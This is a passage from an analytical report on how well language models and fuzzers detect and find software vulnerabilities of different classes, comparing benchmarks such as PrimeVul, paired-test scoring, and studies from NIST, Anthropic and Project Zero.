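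They attribute this to the model memorising surface features of the C and C++ code, such as function names, and treating them as signs of danger. To check, they gave the model trained on 3,100 cases each Java program as a syntax tree, a structured outline of the code, instead of plain text. The false positive rate fell to 0.583 and recall fell from 0.948 to 0.723. J rose from 0.08 to 0.14 while F1 dropped to 0.637, so the model did better with the tree by one measure and worse by the other. The tree didn't help the untrained model, which flagged nearly everything in that format. This supports the idea that training had made the model rely on particular text, though a false positive rate of 0.583 is still far too high to be useful.

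Even labels that are certain can be disputed. Many safe cases in the OWASP Benchmark build a database query in an unsafe way, but replace the visitor's input with fixed text before it reaches the query. Such code has a weakness but no vulnerability, so OWASP counts a warning about it as a false positive, while conceding that some toolmakers consider the warning appropriate. OWASP also had to drop a group of cross-site scripting cases in 2015, after toolmakers disputed its view that an attacker couldn't use cookies.

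SonarSource, which sells a static analyser, discarded 372 of the benchmark's 1,572 injection cases in *Takeaways from building a SAST product*. It rejected 78% of the path traversal cases because they treat merely creating a file object as dangerous, whether or not the program then reads or writes the file. On the remaining 1,200 cases, its own product scored 84. A vendor has an interest in discarding cases that its product gets wrong, but the objection about file objects is reasonable, and it shows that a class score can depend heavily on one decision about where a flaw begins.

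For the sixth SATE, NIST tried to combine the advantages of both kinds of test by putting artificial bugs into real programs. In Wireshark, it added 26 bugs to 49 that developers had made by accident. Among tools that found anything, average recall was 29% on the added bugs and 9% on the natural ones. Delaitre and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the added bugs being simpler, and conclude that those bugs weren't realistic enough.

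The SQL injection tests contained another mistake. In each flawed version, the program pasted a visitor's text into a query using one Java method. The fixed version used a different method, which keeps commands separate from data. A tool could tell the versions apart by looking for the method's name, without understanding how the program handles input. Delaitre and colleagues say that the fixed version should have kept the unsafe method and filtered the input properly. That shortcut may partly explain the tools' high discrimination rates on these bugs.

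### PrimeVul and the paired test

OpenSSF objects that artificial test suites come without patches, so they can't show whether a tool would recognise a fix. Juliet partly answers this by including sound versions of its flawed code, but the test's designers wrote those versions. Patches that developers wrote for real flaws are more convincing evidence.

Researchers had been collecting such patches for years to train models, with poor results. They usually labelled every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, although many fixes also tidy up unrelated code. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 "vulnerable" functions from CodeXGLUE, a widely used dataset, and judged only 24% of the labels correct. In some other datasets, up to 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of functions in the training set.

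Their replacement, PrimeVul, labels a function vulnerable only if it is the only function the fix changed or if the NVD's description of the flaw points to it. In the same kind of check, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions in C and C++, covering 140 CWE entries, and its test set is drawn only from the most recent tenth of the fixes.

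This realistic mix makes accuracy useless as a measure, because a program that always answered "safe" would classify 97.3% of PrimeVul's test functions correctly. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, classified 97.0% correctly after training on PrimeVul, but its F1 was 18%. The same model reached an F1 of 68% when trained and tested on an older dataset, BigVul.

Ding and colleagues proposed two other ways to score models. One is the Vulnerability Detection Score, the share of flaws that a detector misses when it is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. It suits a programmer who will tolerate only a few false alarms. But it only works for detectors with an adjustable threshold, which a chatbot that just answers yes or no doesn't have.

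The other is the paired test, which changed how people judge language models at this task. PrimeVul has 5,480 pairs of functions, each showing the code before and after a patch, with at least 80% of the text shared. A model that relies on a dangerous-looking function name will probably give the same answer for both versions. To get a pair right, it has to detect what the patch changed. NIST had long scored tools on such pairs, but PrimeVul applied the idea to language models, using thousands of real patches.

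Each pair has four possible outcomes. The model can get both versions right (P-C, or pair correctness), call both vulnerable (P-V), call both safe (P-B), or get them the wrong way round (P-R). These shares are enough to work out J. The model flags the vulnerable version in the P-C and P-V pairs, and the safe version in the P-V and P-R pairs, so:

J = (P-C + P-V) − (P-V + P-R) = P-C − P-R

The two scores can diverge, as they did when Sun and Meng tested DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave the model each function alone, then again with a system that searched the rest of the project for relevant code.

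| DeepSeek-V3.2, 100 pairs | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Reversed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 19 | 20 | 49 | 12 | 0.07 |
| With project search | 42 | 38 | 13 | 7 | 0.35 |

A coin flip would get 25 pairs right on average, more than the 19 that the model got right from the function alone, even though the model's J was slightly above zero. The model scored low because it called both versions safe in about half the pairs, which earns no credit under pair correctness. A low score can therefore come from calling most code safe as well as from guessing. StarCoder2 got 2.3% of PrimeVul's pairs right and 1.2% reversed, and called both versions safe in 88.3%. Ding and colleagues also report that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, did no better on the pairs than random guessing. Those models are long out of date, but *SecCodePRM* (2026) still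 uses the same four outcomes for scoring.

Scores with the same name aren't always comparable. In the original test, the model judges each function separately. In *TREAT* (2025), it sees the vulnerable and patched versions together and labels both. It can then compare them and look for an added check, which a reviewer with only the unpatched program can't do.

The labels in paired tests built from real code are also somewhat uncertain, because a patched function is known to be free only of the flaw that the patch fixed. If it contains another flaw and the model finds it, Sun and Meng's scoring counts the finding as a false positive.

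A model can also flag a real flaw for the wrong reason. Sun and Meng used another language model, GPT-4.1, to compare each explanation of a correctly flagged flaw with the CVE description and the patch. On a sample of 50 explanations, GPT-4.1 agreed with two security researchers 96% and 94% of the time. Depending on the model and the set-up, 26% to 55% of the correctly flagged flaws had faulty explanations. The most common error was to blame poor input validation, whatever the actual flaw was. A model that does this can earn points in many classes without being able to tell them apart.

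## Which classes do models recognise best when they are given the code?

In a recognition test, the model does not have to find the right file. In published tests, models have done best on some injection flaws in Python and JavaScript and worst on access control in Python. These results come from small samples, and a larger study of C, C++ and Java found little difference between classes. Every model in these studies is much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026, so the scores are better evidence of which classes are relatively hard than of what current models can do.

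### Visible data flow and missing protection

The sharpest contrast between classes comes from the 100 pairs of Python functions that Sun and Meng collected. Their system, DREA, goes a little beyond recognition. A planning model takes a function, proposes what might be wrong with it and lists the facts needed to check that. A second, smaller model searches the rest of the project for those facts. The two models repeat this for about ten rounds. Sun and Meng used GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 in turn as the planner and scored each by pair correctness.

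| Class | Correct pairs | Pair correctness | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 5 of 7 | 71.4% | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 9 of 13 | 69.2% | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Insecure deserialization (CWE-502) | 3 to 4 of 7 | 42.9% to 57.1% | All three |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 1 to 2 of 7 | 14.3% to 28.6% | All three |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 0 to 1 of 5 | 0% to 20% | All three |

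DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest overall pair correctness, at 42%, so its scores in the first two rows probably overstate how well models recognise those classes relative to the others.

Sun and Meng explain the pattern by distinguishing visible data flow from missing protection. In code injection, a model can follow an outsider's text from where it enters the program to the command that runs it. In an access control flaw, the problem is often a missing check. The code may look ordinary, so the model has to know what ought to be there.

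One of their examples is CVE-2021-43781, a flaw in a Python package that manages draft records. Before publishing a draft, the program checks that the user has permission to publish, but the check ignores which draft the user has chosen, and by default every user passes it. Because a permission check is present, a model that sees only this function has little evidence of a flaw. DREA also analysed the functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts, which all tie the permission check to a particular draft, and could then infer that this one should do the same.

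Some flaws fit both categories. Sun and Meng count cross-site scripting as visible data flow, but they also list its usual cause, inadequate output encoding, as an example of missing protection. The badge printer's flaw also fits both, because a visitor's name flows into a fixed space and nothing checks its length.

The samples are also very small. DeepSeek got nine of 13 pairs right on cross-site scripting (95% Wilson interval 42% to 87%) and one of five on access control (4% to 62%). The comparison is firmer when the classes are pooled, with DeepSeek getting 14 of 20 pairs right in the top two classes and at most three of 12 in the bottom two. If the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce a gap that large only two or three times in 100. But Sun and Meng chose these classes as examples of high and low scores, which exaggerates the gap.

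The models scored low on input validation even though they tended to report poor input validation whatever the actual flaw was. Perhaps they also reported it in the patched versions, which would make them fail the pair.

### SQL injection in JavaScript

SQL injection, another flaw with visible data flow, was the weakness that models recognised best in a JavaScript test from September 2026. In *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, Kaushik, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, all of which are small and old. The models had to say whether each of 125 snippets of real code, 25 for each of five weaknesses, contained a particular weakness. The table shows how often they were right when given no examples or extra training.

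| Class | DeepSeek 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67% | 82% | 84% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 51% | 79% | 77% |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) | 53% | 74% | 53% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 42% | 73% | 46% |
| Injection in general (CWE-74) | 42% | 68% | 51% |

Kaushik and colleagues report scores of 46% to 84% across classes, although their full results, which include other prompts and further training, range from 40% to 85%. They attribute the high scores on SQL injection to its regular form, which often appears as an example in security guides.

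The high scores may reflect the test's design more than the models' skill. If each yes-or-no test used all 125 snippets, the right answer was "no" for 100 of them, so a program that always answered "no" would score 80%. GPT-4o mini's 84% on SQL injection is only five correct answers better, and its 95% interval runs from 77% to 89%, which includes 80%. Every score outside the SQL injection row is below 80%.

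A second finding has the same problem. When Kaushik and colleagues added two examples to the prompt, one with cross-site scripting and one without, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on cross-site scripting rose from 46% to 76%. They conclude that examples help a model recognise a flaw that takes many forms. But the examples may only have made the model answer "no" more often.

Each snippet that called for a "no" contained one of the other four weaknesses, so the test measured how well the models told weaknesses apart but not how often they raised false alarms on safe code. One of the classes, CWE-74, includes the three more specific kinds of injection, so the test could mark a true answer wrong, as in the study by Lopes and colleagues. This may partly explain why the models scored so poorly on CWE-74.

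In a harder version, the models had to choose one of the five labels for each snippet. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 34% of the time, Gemini 29% and DeepSeek 8%, compared with an average of 20% for random guessing.

### Smaller gaps in C, C++ and Java

The main evidence against large differences between classes comes from *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a December 2025 survey of AI for code. Its experiment covered six models: Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o3. For each of three languages, the models judged 400 vulnerable and 400 safe functions from MegaVul, a dataset of real flaws. The table gives the models' average recall for each class, with the number of vulnerable functions in brackets, and omits classes with too few functions.

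| Class | C | C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource management | 90.9% (33) | 89.2% (31) | 87.6% (39) |
| Numeric errors | 88.6% (35) | 86.5% (52) | – |
| Data validation | 87.4% (29) | 86.1% (30) | – |
| Memory buffers | 86.1% (113) | 84.6% (122) | – |
| Pointers | 78.9% (60) | 86.0% (44) | – |
| Authorization | – | – | 90.8% (47) |
| Data neutralization, such as injection | – | – | 87.6% (79) |

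Only the differences in C were statistically significant, and they were small. The survey measures their size with Cramér's V, which is 0 if a flaw's class has no bearing on whether models detect it and 1 if the class settles the matter completely. With two possible outcomes, detected or missed, the formula is:

V = √(χ² ÷ n)

Here χ² measures how far the results depart from what equal detection rates would produce, and n is the number of answers. In C, χ² was 19.73 and V was 0.110. V was 0.042 in C++ and 0.045 in Java.

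Even the result in C may be weaker than it looks. A V of 0.110 implies an n of about 1,620, which is the 270 functions in the C column multiplied by six models. The test therefore treated six models' answers about the same function as independent evidence. If the models tend to get the same functions wrong, those answers provide less evidence than the test assumed. If all six models always agreed, there would be only 270 independent answers. The same differences would then give a χ² of about 3.3, and chance alone would produce differences at least that large about half the time.

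In Java, authorization had the highest recall, whereas Sun and Meng found the reverse for access control in Python. The two results may be compatible, because recall ignores false alarms. The models' average F1 was 0.648 in C, 0.661 in C++ and 0.680 in Java, close to the 0.667 that a program would score by flagging everything. In C, recall was about 86%, which together with the F1 implies that the models also flagged roughly three-quarters of the safe functions. A model that reports a missing permission check everywhere would have high recall on authorization flaws and still get almost no pairs right.

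Paired results for C and C++ are much lower, and the classes show no stable order. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) introduces VentiVul, a test of 263 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The pairs come from 200 vulnerabilities that the makers of Linux and Chromium disclosed from May 2025 onwards. Lu and Lagaisse tested Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Qwen3 and Mistral Small, four open models with 16 to 32 billion parameters that were all released before the first of these disclosures. No model got more than 6% of the pairs right. The models saw one function at a time and had to answer with only a label, which gave them little chance to reason.

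Lu and Lagaisse compared detectors on the five most common weaknesses in their test. DeepSeek-Coder did best on out-of-bounds writes and on null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an address that points to nothing. Qwen2.5-Coder did best on out-of-bounds reads. Two older kinds of detector, trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, had other strengths. No detector scored above 18.18% on any single weakness, a score that could mean as few as two correct pairs out of 11. Lu and Lagaisse call such results "localized successes" and find no model that does consistently well across all five.

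### What might explain the differences

#### Surface cues

Some classes may be easy to flag because the code looks dangerous. *SoK* shows that models respond to appearances. The researchers altered C and C++ functions without changing whether they were vulnerable, for example by giving a function a misleading name or adding a safety check that had no effect. Both changes fooled all the models, while renaming pointers and arrays mostly didn't. Averaged over the different changes, accuracy fell by about 4% for GPT-4o and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, relative to their original scores.

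*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* gives an example of a misleading cue in SQL injection. Fort, who wrote it, works at AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In the example, a short Java program from the OWASP Benchmark puts a visitor's text into a list between two fixed words, deletes the first word, and then builds a database query from the second remaining item. That item is the other fixed word, so the visitor's text never reaches the query. Of the more than 25 models Fort tried, several followed the list correctly, including OpenAI's o3 and the small open model GPT-OSS-20b. Every Anthropic model up to Claude Opus 4.5 failed, as did most versions of GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded.

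Surface cues can therefore raise a model's recall on SQL injection even if it doesn't understand where the data goes. They are a weaker explanation for DeepSeek's results on cross-site scripting and code injection in Python, because those results come from a paired test. But a patch can also add a cue. If it wraps the visitor's text in a well-known cleaning function, a model may recognise the function's name and call the code safe.

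#### Missing context

Access control flaws may be hard because the relevant facts are in other files. Sun and Meng's overall results show that context helps when a model gets it in the right form. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 the whole file raised its pair correctness only from 19% to 26%. When the model searched the project itself, it reached 24% and flagged 64% of the patched functions as vulnerable. It reached 42% only with the full system, in which a second model searched the project and passed on a summary.

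But access control stayed at 0% to 20% even with that system, so access to the code can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek also used about 1.7 million tokens (short pieces of text) on the flaws it missed, compared with about 1.2 million on those it caught. Sun and Meng conclude that the main obstacle is reasoning about security. That is plausible, though a hard flaw would probably take more searching whatever the obstacle was.

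Another possibility is that models can see the code but don't know the rule it breaks. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VulInstruct* by giving models rules drawn from past vulnerabilities. One rule, drawn from a 2013 flaw in a messaging library, requires a program to check a server's name against its security certificate. It led the system to find the same omission in the web filter e2guardian. The rule doesn't appear in either program's code, so this is a clear case of missing protection.

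With such rules, DeepSeek-V3 got 17.2% of PrimeVul pairs right, compared with 3.9% when the prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The gain suggests that missing knowledge is part of the problem. But Zhu and colleagues don't report separate gains for missing protection and visible data flow, so their results can't show whether the rules help more where a check is absent.

#### Language

Classes are unevenly spread across programming languages, so the effect of class is hard to separate from the effect of language. The injection results here come from Python, JavaScript and Java, and the buffer and pointer results come from C and C++. A higher score for injection could mean that injection is easier to recognise or that the models are better at reading Python.

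The six models in the AI-for-code survey did slightly better in Java than in C++, and slightly better in C++ than in C. This order matches how common the languages are on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the survey suggests that the amount of training data may explain it. But on BigVul, another dataset, the same models did better in C than in C++. The language may therefore affect results no more than the choice of which functions to test.

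Pointer errors had the lowest recall of any class in C, but in C++ their recall was level with that of numeric errors and data validation. Differences between classes measured in one language may therefore not hold in another, even a closely related one.

#### Training frequency

Models may also do better on flaws they have seen more often. Zhu and colleagues ranked the 62 types of weakness in their PrimeVul test by frequency and split them in half. The 31 more common types account for 91.7% of the vulnerable samples. The table shows how often three systems both flagged a flaw and identified its root cause. GPTLens uses one set of agents to propose flaws and another to criticise them, and VulTrial uses a mock trial.

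| System | Common weaknesses | Rare weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| VulInstruct | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| GPTLens | 25.8% | 24.9% |
| VulTrial | 21.4% | 14.4% |

All three did better on common weaknesses, as the explanation predicts. But only about 36 of the test's 435 vulnerable functions are in the rare half, roughly one per weakness. VulInstruct's 28.8% on that half has a 95% interval of about 17% to 45%, which includes its score on the common half. Its gap may also come from its collection of past cases, which probably holds more rules about common weaknesses. GPTLens has no such collection, and its gap is less than one percentage point.

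Further training tests the effect of frequency more directly, because researchers can control how many examples of each class a model sees. Kaushik and colleagues trained their models on 200 JavaScript snippets from each of the five classes. If frequency were the main cause of the differences, equal numbers should have evened out the scores. Yet GPT-4o mini still ranged from 58% on cross-site scripting to 84% on SQL injection, and the gap between Gemini's best and worst classes widened from 14 percentage points to 30. These yes-or-no scores are weak evidence, because a program could inflate them by always answering "no", but they don't support the frequency explanation.

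Training data affects which flaws a detector recognises. In the VentiVul test, detectors with the same design did well on different weaknesses depending on their training data. In *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on material that a larger model had helped to prepare, and report that the small models outperformed larger ones. Their test covers more than 30 kinds of weakness, from memory management to permission control. They chose its real-world cases from the CWE Top 25 and other frequent categories, so it provides little evidence of how models handle rare flaws.

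### The "jagged frontier"

The best-known argument that skill varies unpredictably between security tasks is based on a few bugs. In April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for vulnerabilities from the announcement. Fort concluded that AI's ability in security has a "jagged frontier", meaning that it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, price or generation, and that the best model changes from task to task.

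One of the bugs was a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight models in the test found it from a single question, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that makes a comparison between two numbers give the wrong result when they are extremely far apart. Results on this bug varied widely. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem and Kimi K2 most of it, but Qwen3 32B's answer described the code as robust, even though the model had done well on the FreeBSD bug.

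Fort infers that much of the skill behind Anthropic's results was already widely available, and that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

A reader, Chase Brower, soon found a serious gap in the FreeBSD test when he gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched version of the function and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions three times on each of six models. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but recognised the patched version as safe in only six of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three of the others, including DeepSeek R1, flagged both versions in every run.

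The models also had a lot of help. Fort had already picked out the right function, told them that it handles login data from the network, and pointed out that a certain length value comes from the incoming message. The bug is that the code trusts that length, so the last hint nearly gives away the answer. Somebody searching a whole operating system wouldn't know which function to give these hints about. Fort also acknowledges that the prompt may have nudged the models towards reporting a flaw.

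Fort acknowledges that the tests don't measure unaided search, but argues that a good system can narrow down the code first and that cheap models can make up for weaker reasoning by checking everything. That could work, but only if something filters out the false alarms. Fort agrees that a separate checking stage is essential, so the perfect score on FreeBSD is weaker evidence of what the cheap models can do alone than it first appears.

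The two bugs are even weaker evidence about classes. A broad profile could put both under memory safety, since each ends with the program misusing memory, but nearly all the variation in the results is between the two bugs. A tester who used only one of them would therefore judge small models excellent at memory safety if it was the FreeBSD bug, and most of them poor if it was the OpenBSD bug.

By the Wilson formula, one success on one bug is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 21% to 100%. Testing eight models on the same bug narrows this range very little, because a bug that is easy for one model is probably easy for the others. For a model that recognises about half the flaws in a class, an evaluator would need nearly 100 unrelated flaws to estimate its success rate to within ten percentage points. Those flaws would also have to be a fair sample of the class, whereas Anthropic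 picked these two for an announcement.

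## Which classes do models find when they search whole programs?

Fort's test gave the models the function that contained the bug, but in a search test a model has to find that function itself. Carlini and colleagues report that the bugs Mythos Preview found this way in early 2026 were mainly memory errors. By December, Anthropic's models were also finding logic bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The published results don't show which class models find best, because hardly any include the number of flaws of each class that a model missed.

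### How oracles shape a search

An oracle affects what a model finds as well as what its developers can confirm. Whole-program searches use agents, which are models that run tools over many steps and act on the results. An agent looking for a buffer overflow can try an input, run the program under a memory checker, and change the input if the checker reports no error. An agent looking for a way to open another customer's invoices has no such checker, so it has to judge for itself whether the output shows a flaw.

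In October 2026 Anthropic announced a scanner that searches open-source projects for free. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes what it found in radare2, a program of more than a million lines that the programmer pancake maintains mostly alone. Two weeks after signing up, pancake received 372 reports, with steps to reproduce each bug and crash logs from the memory checker AddressSanitizer. Pancake spotted no false positives, and years of fuzzing and static analysis had missed these bugs. The scanner compiled radare2 with AddressSanitizer and checked its findings by running the program. A search built around a memory checker will mostly report memory errors, even if the model notices other flaws.

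When there is no ready-made oracle, an agent can write its own. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of more than 100 Python packages and infer rules that the code should obey. The agent then tested each rule on many generated inputs. It found a function in the numerical library NumPy that sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that contains only positive ones. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a similar loop, in which a model writes down its assumptions about the code and a fuzzer searches for inputs that violate them.

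Inferred rules are less reliable than crashes as evidence of a bug. The Python agent produced 984 reports, and when Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them, 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting. In one case, the agent noticed that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that the function was working as intended because it was using a different calendar. All 112 bugs that Anthropic reported to Firefox's makers, however, were real. A newer model found the Firefox bugs, so the use of crashes instead of inferred rules may not explain the whole difference.

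People can also build an oracle for one kind of logic bug. Drescher (2026) does this in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* for flaws in site isolation, the browser feature that keeps different websites apart. Such an oracle lets researchers count the bugs in one narrow class, but other logic bugs remain as hard to confirm as before.

### Anthropic's search for logic bugs

Anthropic published a study in December 2026 that compared four ways of using a model to find logic bugs. Pogorelec reports that the test set contained 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The researchers ran each method three times on each bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a bug counted as rediscovered if at least one input succeeded in any of the three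 runs.

In the blind trials, the model received only the source code. In the informed trials, it was also told which rule the program broke. The table shows how many of the 21 bugs Claude Mythos 5 found.

| Method | How it works | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads the code and looks for flaws | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | The model tries to prove the code correct, and a step that fails points to a possible bug | 8 | 21 |
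| Symbolic execution | A tool treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and works out which values would break a rule | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | A fuzzer generates inputs, with help from the model | 0 | 1 |

The count of 13 bugs for symbolic execution overstates what that method contributed. The model found the bugs by reading the source code, and the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two.

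A missing oracle could explain why fuzzing failed in the blind trials, but not why it found only one bug when the model knew the rule. Some of these bugs may need unusual inputs that a fuzzer rarely generates.

Knowing the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs found by code review and more than doubled the number found by proofs. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that models recognised more flaws when they had rules from past vulnerabilities. But a rule also helps the model decide where to look. For example, a model that knows a compression program must restore every file exactly can ignore the code that prints help messages or reads settings. The gap between the two trials therefore reflects both the difficulty of working out the rule and the difficulty of searching a large program.

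The scores also depend on the three attempts. If every bug were equally hard, code review would need only a 22% chance of success per run to find 11 of 21 bugs in three runs:

1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.52

The scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, so a model could submit 999 useless inputs and one good one and still get full credit. That is reasonable for a test of recall, but a programmer using the same method on new code would have to sort through the guesses without a patched version to compare against.

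With 21 bugs, the blind results can't show whether code review is better than proofs. The 95% Wilson intervals are 32% to 72% for code review and 21% to 59% for proofs.

#### Growth across models and prior knowledge

The differences between models are much larger. The researchers gave nine models the blind code review task. Pogorelec reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13. The intervals for Sonnet 4.5 (1% to 23%) and Mythos 5.2 (50% to 86%) don't overlap, so luck is a poor explanation for the rise. Anthropic released these two models little more than a year apart, so a low score on logic bugs from 2025 is weak evidence about current models.

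Memorisation could explain part of the rise. Some of the bugs had been public for years, and a newer model's training data may have covered more of them. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the source code. Antipov reports that the newer models had memorised some of the old bugs. This check can miss others, because a model may fail to describe a bug when asked but recognise it when shown the code.

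The models also found 316 bugs in the old versions that weren't in the test set, and memory can't easily explain those finds. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127. Those 127 are better evidence of skill than the rediscoveries, but nobody knows how many similar bugs the models missed.

#### New bugs in four other targets

Anthropic also searched macOS, the Linux kernel, the Rust compiler and Caliptra, an open-source security component for chips. The label "logic bug" fits the results only loosely.

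Code review found a flaw in a macOS helper program that runs with full administrator rights. Anthropic says any local user could have used it to change the ownership of system files and take control of the computer. Apple attributed the flaw to a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of two operations. An analyst could therefore file it under logic, access control or timing. The Caliptra flaw, which developers have fixed, also involved timing, because an attacker could replace the chip's firmware after the security check but before the chip loaded it.

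Anthropic used informal proofs to check Linux's eBPF verifier, which inspects small programs before the kernel runs them and should reject any that could misuse memory. The proofs revealed more than 100 errors in the verifier's logic. In one, which dated from 2020, the verifier applied a rule about pointers to a kind of comparison the rule didn't cover, so it accepted programs that could read memory unsafely.

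The Rust bug is similar. Rust's compiler is supposed to reject ordinary code that could access invalid memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that the compiler accepted even though it read memory after releasing it. The mistake had been in the compiler since 2019 and was one of several dozen Claude found. Anthropic considers them bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the traditional sense.

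The eBPF and Rust mistakes are both logic bugs that can lead to memory errors, so their class depends on whether researchers label the cause or the effect. The Rust bug had an oracle, a memory checker called Miri that detects the invalid access when the five-line program runs. But Miri couldn't have found the bug alone, because someone first had to write that program.

These finds still needed human checking. Faisal reports that Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, isn't a Rust expert, so he asked experienced Rust developers to verify the example before reporting it. Other candidates haven't been reported yet, to avoid sending Rust's maintainers many poor reports.

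#### The limits of four code bases

The recall figures come from only four programs, and 17 of the 21 bugs come from two of them. If a model is good at analyzing SQLite, that could affect nine results at once, so the Wilson intervals understate the uncertainty.

All four programs also take an input and return an output, which lets a grader compare the fixed and unfixed versions automatically. None has customers with separate accounts and permissions. A model that found 15 of these 21 bugs might do much better or much worse at finding access control flaws in a web shop, even though many studies would call both kinds logic bugs.

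### A fuzzer and an agent on the same program

If fuzzers already find most of what a model finds, the model adds little to an attacker's abilities. The most direct test of this is *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero. It compares two tools Google uses to search V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines, and Big Sleep is an agent that reads new code changes once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

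Groß counted the reports that each tool produced from April to September 2026. The leader depends on what counts as a report.

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 316 | 441 |
| Reports marked as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the top row partly because it reported many faults in V8's configuration. For example, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't yet work properly. These were real bugs, but they had little effect on security. Fuzzilli leads in the middle row partly because its reports include many duplicates. Google's system compares crashes to identify repeated reports, but one bug can crash the program in slightly different ways and appear as several. Groß therefore counted a vulnerability report as actionable only if developers hadn't marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour,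 and at least one fix referred to it. 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports met these conditions, compared with 47% of Big Sleep's.

Removing duplicates may also have affected the comparison, because when both tools find the same vulnerability, the later report can be dropped. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within a few hours, while Big Sleep runs daily, so Fuzzilli may be credited with more of the shared finds.

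The bug reports from those six months suggest that the tools overlapped on 25% of vulnerabilities. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at roughly 60%. The overlap matters for judging what Big Sleep adds, but even the higher estimate leaves about 40% that one tool could find but the other couldn't. Groß recommends using both.

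An agent can find the configuration faults by reading, while a JavaScript fuzzer is poorly suited to detecting them. The same is true of variants of old bugs. Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found a vulnerability in SQLite that existing fuzzers had missed. It argued that fuzzing often fails to catch variants of flaws that developers have already patched, and thought models were better suited to looking for such variants than to searching without a starting point. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.6 looking at past fixes and searching for similar bugs that nobody had addressed.

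Models also have an advantage when code accepts only very specific inputs. For example, a program may reject any file whose checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, is wrong. Almost every random change makes the checksum wrong, so a simple fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind the check. A model can read the checksum formula and calculate the right number. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* provides some evidence from Java programs, where its agents worked out inputs that met such conditions and triggered 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that the fuzzer Jazzer had missed.

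Fuzzers, by contrast, have the advantage of trying enormous numbers of combinations, including harmless-looking ones that no careful reader would think to test. For example, a crash in a JavaScript engine may require three unrelated features to interact in an unusual order, and a model that reads each feature separately can easily miss it.

Most of the V8 vulnerabilities are probably memory errors, since the tools report through a system that sorts crashes. If so, much of the difference between Fuzzilli and Big Sleep lies within one broad class, and a profile with a single score for memory safety would hide it. V8 is unusually well tested, and Fuzzilli was built for engines like it, so a comparison on a program with little fuzzing could give a different result.

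### Three models on the same code

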